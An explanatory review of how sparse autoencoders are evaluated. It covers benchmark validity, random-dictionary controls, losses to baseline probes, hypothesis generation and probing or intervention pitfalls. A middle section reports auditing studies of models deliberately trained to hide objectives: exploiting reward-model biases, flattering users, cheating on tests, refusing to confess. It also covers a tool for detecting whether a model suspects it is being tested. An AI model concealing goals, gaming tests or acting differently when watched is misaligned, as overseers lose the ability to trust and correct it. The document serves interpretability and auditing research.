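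Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, with the exact directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact values on every input. With 10 latents ablated, it got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the test ablates a fixed number of latents. In a perfect dictionary, one or two latents could carry the unwanted cue, so ablating eight or nine more risks removing something useful. An SAE that spreads the cue over 10 latents wouldn't have this problem. This would also explain the negative correlation when the test ablates 500 latents.

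Even so, SCR's correlation of +0.65 at its usual setting is respectable, and higher than that of single-feature probing with 16 latents. But the correlation for trained SAEs ranged from −0.10 to +0.90 when Chanin changed how often the features occurred or how much their strengths varied. The extremes are uncertain because each variant had only five trained SAEs, but people who use SCR on a language model can't know which variant their model resembles.

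TPP did worse. With 10 latents ablated, its scores didn't correlate with recovery on features common enough for the SAEs to learn. The correlation was +0.42 on rarer features, which were meant to be a negative control because the SAEs weren't expected to have latents for them.

Even with SCR and TPP excluded, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and RAVEL in SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best on the artificial data, by both scores. But when Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same data, Matryoshka SAEs had the worst recovery. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, had the best, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test it. The teams also used different training settings, and Korznikov and colleagues scored recovery by how similar true features were to their nearest latents, without matching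 them one to one. So even when researchers know the true features, the best design can depend on how they train the SAEs and measure recovery.

TopK was also an exception on the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues created. It recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered at most 9%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

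### Limits of the audit

The training experiments use one language model, Gemma-2-2B. The repeat runs also use GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, where the pattern of noise was similar.

The artificial data is a bigger limitation because it is built on the assumption that features are sparse directions. If a language model spreads some concepts over curves or larger subspaces, there is no single true direction for a latent to match, and the recovery score doesn't apply. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features to include or how strongly to correlate them. A test that fails on this data is unlikely to do better on a real model, whose features are presumably messier, but one that passes may still fail there. The evidence against SCR and TPP is therefore stronger than the evidence for probing.

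Chanin helped create both SAEBench and the artificial data, so the criticism of SAEBench is less likely to come from hostility to the suite. It would still be good for someone else to repeat the test on their own artificial data.

### Random dictionaries on a real model

Researchers can use random controls to check a benchmark's validity on a real model without knowing the model's features. If a high score is supposed to show that a dictionary has learned those features, a random dictionary should score low.

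Chanin tried two such controls on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions, so that every latent was active at the right times but had another latent's direction. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that gave it the same sparsity as the original:

| Test | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
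| Probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions made no difference to probing or automated interpretability, because these tests depend only on when latents are active. They can't detect a dictionary whose directions are all wrong. Dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin advises, leaves RAVEL as the only test in this table that checks the directions.

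The fully random SAE did worse on every test, though the gap on TPP is less certain than the others because the trained SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs. But the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE, and its interpretability score is also fairly high. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that the interpretability score depends on how well a language model writes and applies a description, as well as on how clear the latent is.

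Korznikov and colleagues made their controls harder to beat by fixing one part of the SAE at random and training the rest. These are their results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents, also on Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
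| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

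The scores are close, but the paper's summary makes them look closer than they are because it compares the trained SAE with whichever control did best on each test. No single control came close on all of them. Probing uses only the encoder, and the control that did best at it, the one with fixed random directions, had a trained encoder. With a random encoder instead, accuracy with one latent fell from 0.721 to 0.638, a large drop on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Fixing the directions at random lowered the RAVEL score to 0.554. Each test's score therefore falls when the part it relies on is random.

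The directions "near a random start" can also move further than the name suggests. They must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point, so they can turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far towards a true feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, while two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This control can therefore learn quite a lot about the model.

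It is still surprising that it matched the trained SAE on RAVEL. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with a true feature to about 0.3, it scored 0.681. RAVEL trains a mask that can copy any number of latents, so many imprecise latents may together have the same effect as a few precise ones. If so, a good RAVEL score is weak evidence about any individual latent.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison for two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the controls were equally good. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, barely above the score for changing nothing. The test could therefore hardly have separated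 good SAEs from bad ones there.

The team presents its results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. It recommends that anyone proposing a new design train all three controls on the same data and report the gap on each metric.

### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Another kind of control trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomised network. This tests whether a score depends on anything the network has learned, but not whether the SAE has found the network's features.

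Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Their interpretability test was like SAEBench's, except that the language model judged whether marked tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and so were several measures of reconstruction. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower.

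Another control removed the regularities in the input. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Interpretability scores fell to about chance, which suggests that much of the score comes from the text. A random network still responds similarly to the word "cat" each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and "the word cat" is an easy description to check. In toy experiments, small random networks preserved the sparse structure of their inputs and may even have increased it.

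Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two kinds of network. For each latent, they computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, however, since it was also high when every token had a fresh random vector. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones, only that average interpretability scores don't show it.

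In the similar control that Karvonen and colleagues ran for SAEBench, SAEs for the trained network generally scored significantly higher, except on TPP. A medical-imaging study found a large difference on tasks but much less of one in reconstruction. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on about 910,000 CT and MRI images using two trained image models and an untrained copy of one of them. They measured reconstruction by the share of variance explained, and also tested how well the SAEs' latents could be used to classify the anatomy in an image:

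| Network | Variance explained by the SAEs | Anatomy tasks (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, trained on medical images | 0.890–0.941 | 90% of the raw activations' 0.907 |
| DINOv3, trained on general images | 0.649–0.841 | 93% of the raw activations' 0.912 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 |

The ranges cover 32 SAEs per network, and the percentages are for the best ones. Reconstruction alone doesn't distinguish DINOv3 from the untrained network, because DINOv3's whole range lies inside the untrained network's. Their scores on the anatomy tasks differ widely.

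The difference comes from what each score compares the SAE with. Reconstruction compares the SAE's output with the network's own activations. A network with random weights also produces patterned activations, so an SAE can reconstruct them well even if they have little to do with anatomy. The anatomy labels come from outside the network, so an SAE can score well on them only if its latents separate, say, images with a kidney from images without one. Random weights don't make that distinction easy to read from the activations.

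But this also means much of the gap is due to the network. A probe on the raw activations would probably show a similar gap, as it did in the control by Karvonen and colleagues. To find out what the SAE itself contributed, Wesp and colleagues would have had to compare it with a random dictionary on the same trained network.

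## What losing to a baseline shows, and tasks without labels

Simpler methods have beaten SAEs in most of the detection and steering tests described so far. People conclude from this that nobody should use SAEs for those tasks, that current SAEs are flawed, or that latents aren't the model's features. The first conclusion needs the least extra evidence, and the last needs the most.

### From a lost comparison to a bad dictionary

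Someone who needs a detector has good reason to choose the baseline if it performs better with their own data, labels and budget. It is also worth checking whether the SAE adds anything to the baseline, because a method that does worse on average may catch cases the better one misses. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test of whether SAE probes improved a set of other methods.

To blame the SAE, we also need to know how well a perfect dictionary would have done, meaning one whose latents match the model's features exactly. The gap then has two parts:

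baseline − SAE = (baseline − perfect dictionary) + (perfect dictionary − SAE)

An SAE's flaws explain only the gap between a probe on its latents and a probe on a perfect dictionary. Suppose a linear probe is 95% accurate and a probe on SAE latents is 88% accurate. If a perfect dictionary would allow 96%, the SAE's flaws account for eight points. If it would allow only 89%, they account for one point, and the other six are due to the task or to the way people use latents. Nobody has a perfect dictionary for a language model, so researchers can measure this split only on artificial data. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues did so, the true dictionary beat the linear probe, so the SAEs' flaws explain why they lost to the probe.

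On other tasks, a probe limited to a few latents could lose to a dense probe even if the dictionary were perfect, because the dense probe's direction can blend many features. Suppose a prompt's harmfulness is the sum of ten independent, equally important cues, each with its own latent. A dense probe can add up all ten, but a single latent has a correlation of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, with the total, and five latents together reach √(5/10), or about 0.71.

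This excuse doesn't apply if the probe may use every latent. When a dictionary reconstructs activations without error, a linear probe on its latents can exactly match any linear probe on the activations. Even a dictionary with meaningless latents would pass this test if it reconstructed perfectly, so the test measures what information the SAE kept. Limiting the probe to a few latents tests whether single latents match the concept.

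Losing to a baseline is even weaker evidence that latents in general aren't the model's features, because most probes use at most a hundred or so latents out of many thousands, and the selection method may have picked the wrong ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often bad dictionaries lose than good ones. If bad ones lose 90% of the time on some task and good ones lose 60% of the time, a loss multiplies the odds that a dictionary is bad by 1.5, which turns even odds into a 60% chance. If good ones lose only 10% of the time, a loss turns even odds into a 90% chance. Evidence from repeated losses on tasks like the first adds up slowly, especially if the losses all have the same cause.

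### Labels, prompts, effort and cost

In the probing tests, the SAE probe and the linear probe both used labels to choose and weight their inputs, but only the linear probe could use them to choose its direction. This comparison is fair for someone who has labels and can use them freely. But it is a harsh test of how well an SAE learns without labels, because the SAE must already represent the concept, while the linear probe is trained on labeled examples of it.

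An SAE method and its baseline can differ in other ways even when they use the same labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* discusses a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The first result came from layer 20 and the second from layer 25, so the survey concludes only that the complete procedure using raw activations beat the one using SAE latents. The layer or the way of choosing it could explain part of the gap.

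Prompting has a different advantage, as Peng, Movva and colleagues point out in *Position*, the paper on discovering unknowns. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention this concept" is an easy instruction. AxBench therefore compares a dictionary with a method that benefits from a great deal of training for almost exactly this task. A fairer test of the dictionary would use models that resist the prompt, such as models trained to hide something.

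The effort put into each method also affects the comparison, because most methods improve when someone works on them for another week. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted SAEs to win, so any bias in their effort probably favoured SAEs, which makes their negative result more convincing.

If a dictionary takes C resources to train and c to use on each task, then spreading the training over n tasks brings the total per task to C/n + c. Training an SAE for a single detector is therefore a worse choice than training a linear probe, but someone who uses a public SAE avoids nearly all of C. Smith and colleagues add that even several successes might not justify the resources the field spends on training and research.

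Someone who just wants to get a job done can use whatever works best without knowing why SAEs lost, and Smith and colleagues take much the same view of their own result. The explanation matters more to someone deciding whether to improve SAEs, since a fixable fault and an unsuitable task call for different responses. Using whatever works best also only settles cases where a rival method exists, and nobody can train a linear probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

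### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues base their case for SAEs on this point. In detection, steering and unlearning, a person supplies the concept and the method acts on it. In discovery, the method has to supply the concept, for example when a researcher asks what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, but the researcher may not know beforehand that it predicts clicks.

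They accept that an SAE loses information, which puts it at a disadvantage when the concept is known. When the concept is unknown, an SAE provides a list short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* similarly argues that SAEs supply a large space of hypotheses.

One of their examples comes from Anthropic's work on how Claude writes rhymes. The first line of a couplet ended with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". A "rabbit" latent was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. A latent for animals in general would not have settled whether the model had planned the rhyme.

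Errors also do less harm in discovery, according to Peng, Movva and colleagues. If a latent suggests that surprise predicts clicks, a researcher can label headlines for surprise directly and test the idea without the latent. In detection, all of the latent's mistakes end up in the final result.

This is a good point about false discoveries, but it doesn't help with missed ones. If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, or if another latent has absorbed it, nobody will get the chance to test it. The paper also fits its distinction to existing results, so the distinction needs to be tested on new discovery tasks where SAEs could lose. Peng, Movva and colleagues allow that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts, and that some people will consider those concepts more important.

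### Hypotheses about headlines, speeches and reviews

The best evidence for their view is in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). Movva, Peng and colleagues start with texts that have a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. They train an SAE on embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts, and select the latents that best predict the outcome. For each latent, a language model then reads texts on which it is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active, and describes the difference. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

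They prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. If the outcome Y lies between 0 and 1, let

S = |average Y with the concept − average Y without it|

and define S for a latent in the same way, according to whether it is active. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share on which the latent is inactive. If a latent has an S of 0.30, and m and q are both 0.9, then δ is 0.11 and the description must have an S of at least 0.19. If m falls to 0.7, δ rises to 0.33 and the lower bound falls below zero, so this argument needs very accurate descriptions.

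For the main test, each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini labelled new texts for each concept, and a regression tested all 20 at once, with a strict threshold (p < 0.0025) to allow for the number of tests. These are the numbers of hypotheses that passed:

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Time and cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
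| NLParam: name the units of a network trained on the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 905 minutes, $69.92 |
| BERTopic: group similar texts into topics | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC: ask a language model for hypotheses | 3 | 12 | 5 | 575 minutes, $11.02 |

The SAE scored 45 out of 60 in total, and the best baseline scored 24. To limit cost, Movva and colleagues gave NLParam and HypoGeniC at most 20,000 training texts, while the SAE used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. The extra data may explain part of the SAE's lead on those two datasets, but it can't explain the lead on headlines, where every method could use all the training data.

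Some of the hypotheses were also new. An older study of the same speeches had found phrases typical of each party. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger SAE run raised this to 0.74.

Counting significant hypotheses favors a method that picks distinct latents, because varied hypotheses raise the count. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, though partly with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment", which nearly restate the rating. More basically, this SAE describes the texts, not how a language model works. Its success is good evidence that SAEs are useful, but it gives little reason to think that latents are a model's features.

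Other researchers have adapted the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects latents while controlling for other variables, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text.

### Finding differences between two models

The SAE's advantage did not appear in a later discovery task. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences between two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. One method ran the responses through a third model with an SAE and picked the latents whose frequency differed most between the two models. The baseline had a language model describe the differences between each pair of responses, grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group.

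Nobody had a full list of the true differences, so the team tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A language model judged whether the hypothesis applied to a pair of responses and whether it named the right model:

frequency = (pairs where it applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it names the right model) / (pairs where it applies)

One hypothesis, that a model gave more harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids a problem with scores calculated as correct pairs minus incorrect ones. A hypothesis that applies to 5% of pairs and is always right would get the same score as one that applies to every pair and is right 52.5% of the time.

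The SAE method's hypotheses and the baseline's scored about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting a panel of language models rated them. The SAE method tended to find small details. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, while the baseline reported more tables. In another comparison, only the baseline found that one model's responses averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496.

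Neither method found one model's hidden assumption that the user was female, because the responses to these prompts rarely showed it. An SAE trained on that model's activations might have had a better chance. Still, the differences in this study were unknown concepts in Peng, Movva and colleagues' sense, and a language model with no SAE found them about as well as the SAE method did. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore can't fully predict when SAEs will outperform baselines.

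### Finding flaws in a dataset

The question-mark latent that Smith and colleagues noticed is a small discovery of this kind. They also found that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket. The SAE doesn't have to come from the model being studied, since the flaw is in the data. Someone could use Gemma 2 and its public SAEs to check a dataset before training a probe on a much larger model.

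Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent helped them find mislabeled sentences. In a dataset of human and AI writing, they used latents to discover that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

They then found the same flaws with ordinary linear probes, by looking at the texts in a large general collection that the probes scored highest. SAEs were much more convenient, partly because Neuronpedia already had pages for the latents. The team also expects the probe method to fail on some datasets. A probe has only one direction, so its top-scoring texts mostly show the strongest cue, while separate latents can show the second and third strongest.

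These examples show that SAEs can save time, but nobody measured how much. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, and think SAEs might do best on it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Audits are a harder test of discovery, because the model may be hiding the answer. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them identified the objective.

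Smith and colleagues cite this study as a reason to keep using SAEs for exploring strange behaviour. But four teams are a small sample, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Later researchers replaced the people with AI agents on the same model. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including the documents about the made-up study, but failed with an SAE trained without those documents. The successful SAE may have been little more than an elaborate way to search the training data.

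Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. They varied the training methods to produce 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made 10 guesses about the behaviour.

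With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another language model generate varied passages for the target model to continue as plain text. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Tools based on prompting still did best, even though these models were supposed to resist questioning, which gave prompting less of an advantage than in AxBench.

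In one case an SAE clearly helped. An agent that could only chat with a model failed in 15 of 16 runs to identify that the model criticised AI regulation. With the SAE, latents about governance and regulation led the agent towards the behaviour, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. Several other tools did better, including two based on prompting that succeeded in 15.

Some failures came from how the agent used the latents. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A latent for the format of competitive programming problems was active, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which is far behind today's best models, and a stronger one might make better use of such clues. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama, so it may have lacked latents for what the extra training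 added.

### Tools that translate activations into text

Some newer alternatives to SAEs describe activations in words. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training an oracle on about 45,000 explained SAE latents gave modest gains on some classification tasks but almost none on audits.

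A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. One language model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both models for a small reconstruction error, as with an SAE, but the NLA uses text instead of latents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, compared NLAs with SAEs on the Claude model that exploited reward-model biases. They trained both on general data at the same layer, without the documents about the made-up study. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the model's training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. The SAEs had latents for single habits, such as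 adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected the habits.

The comparison wasn't equal, because the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation and so already contained its knowledge of the made-up study. An SAE doesn't start with that knowledge. An auditor can make that copy too, so the result is still a good reason to use an NLA, but it is much weaker evidence that the SAE's latents are wrong. The team also changed its grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that they gave too little. The output of NLAs from a later layer never mentioned reward models.

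NLAs take a lot of compute. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, after an earlier training stage. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so running it over a long conversation is impractical. An SAE takes much less compute to run.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also produce made-up details. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA might name a king whom the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites research finding that the output of such tools often reflects the tool's own knowledge rather than the studied model's, and that existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone, without the activations. So a good score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a tool has extracted any information from the model's activations.

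*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that partly avoids this problem. Researchers trained models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. NLAs made for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied the word from the text, though they might have guessed it from the hints.

### Scoring a discovery without a list of answers

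A hypothesis about headlines is easy to score, because anyone can label new headlines and check whether it holds. This labelling shows how many of a method's discoveries are true, but not how many it missed. Researchers can also count misses if they plant a behaviour in a model, as in AuditBench. But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, since a little extra training tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

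Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it. This is a proxy, like an SAE's reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims. Explanations also contained about as many false claims late in training as early on, even though reconstruction had improved.

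A better check is to change something that should affect the model's belief and see whether the measurement changes as expected. The team used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. If NLAs detect this suspicion, it should appear in their output more often in tests than in real use, more often when researchers steer the model towards it, and less often when a test looks more realistic. The results broadly matched all three predictions. This is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for when no direct standard exists. It supports using the measure to compare situations, but it doesn't show that a score of 20% means the model is 20% confident it is being tested.

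Sometimes a discovery also leads to evidence that people can inspect directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

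## Whether success at a task identifies the model's own concept

A latent that detects a concept perfectly may match a feature of the model, but a latent that matches no feature can get the same score, so one success is only weak evidence of a match.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Suppose a model's activation has two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 when fact A is true and 0 when it is false, and b encodes fact B in the same way. Each fact is true half the time, independently of the other, so all four combinations are equally common.

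Dictionary 1 has one latent for A and one for B. Dictionary 2 has three latents, which an SAE's encoder can compute from the same activation:

"A and B" = ReLU(a + b − 1)

"A without B" = ReLU(a − b)

"B without A" = ReLU(b − a)

With decoder directions (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), dictionary 2 rebuilds every activation exactly, and so does dictionary 1. The table gives the best accuracy (%) that a linear classifier can reach with one or two latents:

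| Concept to detect | Dictionary 1, one latent | Dictionary 2, one latent | Dictionary 1, two latents | Dictionary 2, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| "A and B" | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| "A without B" | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 50 | 75 | 75 | 100 |

With one latent, dictionary 1 wins on A and dictionary 2 wins on "A and B", so the choice of tasks decides which dictionary looks better. With two latents, the dictionaries tie on the first three tasks, and dictionary 2 wins on the last. That win is not evidence that the model represents combinations of facts, because the activation contains only a and b, and the encoder of dictionary 2 combines them.

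The SAE's training loss is lower for dictionary 2, as it was for the "apple" latent earlier. When decoder directions have length one, the latents' values add up to about 0.85 on average in dictionary 2, compared with 1 in dictionary 1.

An intervention can help identify which concept the model uses. Suppose later layers read only a, and the model answers "yes" when a is 1. Zeroing dictionary 1's latent for A changes the answer whenever A is true, and zeroing its latent for B never does. In dictionary 2, zeroing "A and B" also changes the answer every time that latent is active, so someone who ran only this test might conclude that the model uses the combination. Switching off "A and B" and switching on "A without B" is more informative, because it removes B and keeps A. The answer stays the same, so the later layers must be reading A alone. If they read the combination, the answer would change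 every time.

### Information the model doesn't use

In this example, a probe for B is 100% accurate even though the later layers don't use B. A probe on a real model may also learn the task from its labels and use the activations only to recognise the inputs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorising in this way. They used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, with 45 possible tags. For a control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that every "dog" might count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. They define

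selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer.

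*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as unlike natural language, because a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas in the control task it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task and so appeared less selective than the probes it was compared with, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy, and doesn't need the same tuning of the probe.

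These objections concern the design of one control more than its purpose, which is to find out how well the probe could do using only a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will help a model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

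Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measuring how much worse BERT became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy for a property was uncorrelated with the property's importance for word prediction.

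A removal that has no effect is also hard to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tried removal on a logical-inference dataset designed to depend on two known features. Removing both features left performance mostly unaffected, and so did removing information about the correct answer. The paper concludes that the procedure very likely removed too little. A procedure can also remove too much. Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent, so it helps to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

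### Interventions that open a new route

If an intervention changes the output as expected, the concept seems to be in use. But the intervention may work through a route that the model never takes by itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

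output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Here h₁ carries the input but has no effect on the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, and the input affects the output only through h₃.

They then patch the network by running it on a second input and copying the part of that activation along a chosen direction into the original run. Suppose the original input is 1, the second is 5, and the direction is an equal mix of h₁ and h₂. Patching changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though h₃, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The output changes because the direction mixes h₁ and h₂, so the difference in h₁ between the two inputs also raises h₂ from 0 to 2.

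Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the earlier task where John gives a drink to Mary. The model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns its own directions from labels, they looked for this information in two places. One was an MLP, a block of neurons within a layer, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They measured

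effect = 1 − (preference for the right name after patching) / (preference before)

where the preference is the logarithm of how many times likelier the right name is than the wrong one. Above 100%, the average preference has switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | Effect | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
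| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main attention heads for the task ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from a part that can't normally influence the output, while the residual-stream direction hardly depended on such a part. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Because such a direction exists whatever the weights are, finding one can't reveal much about what the MLP learned.

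Successful unlearning, like other successful edits, is weak evidence about where a model stored the knowledge. Makelov and colleagues show that some edits to a model's weights are nearly equivalent to interventions along one direction, which can explain why researchers have been able to change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

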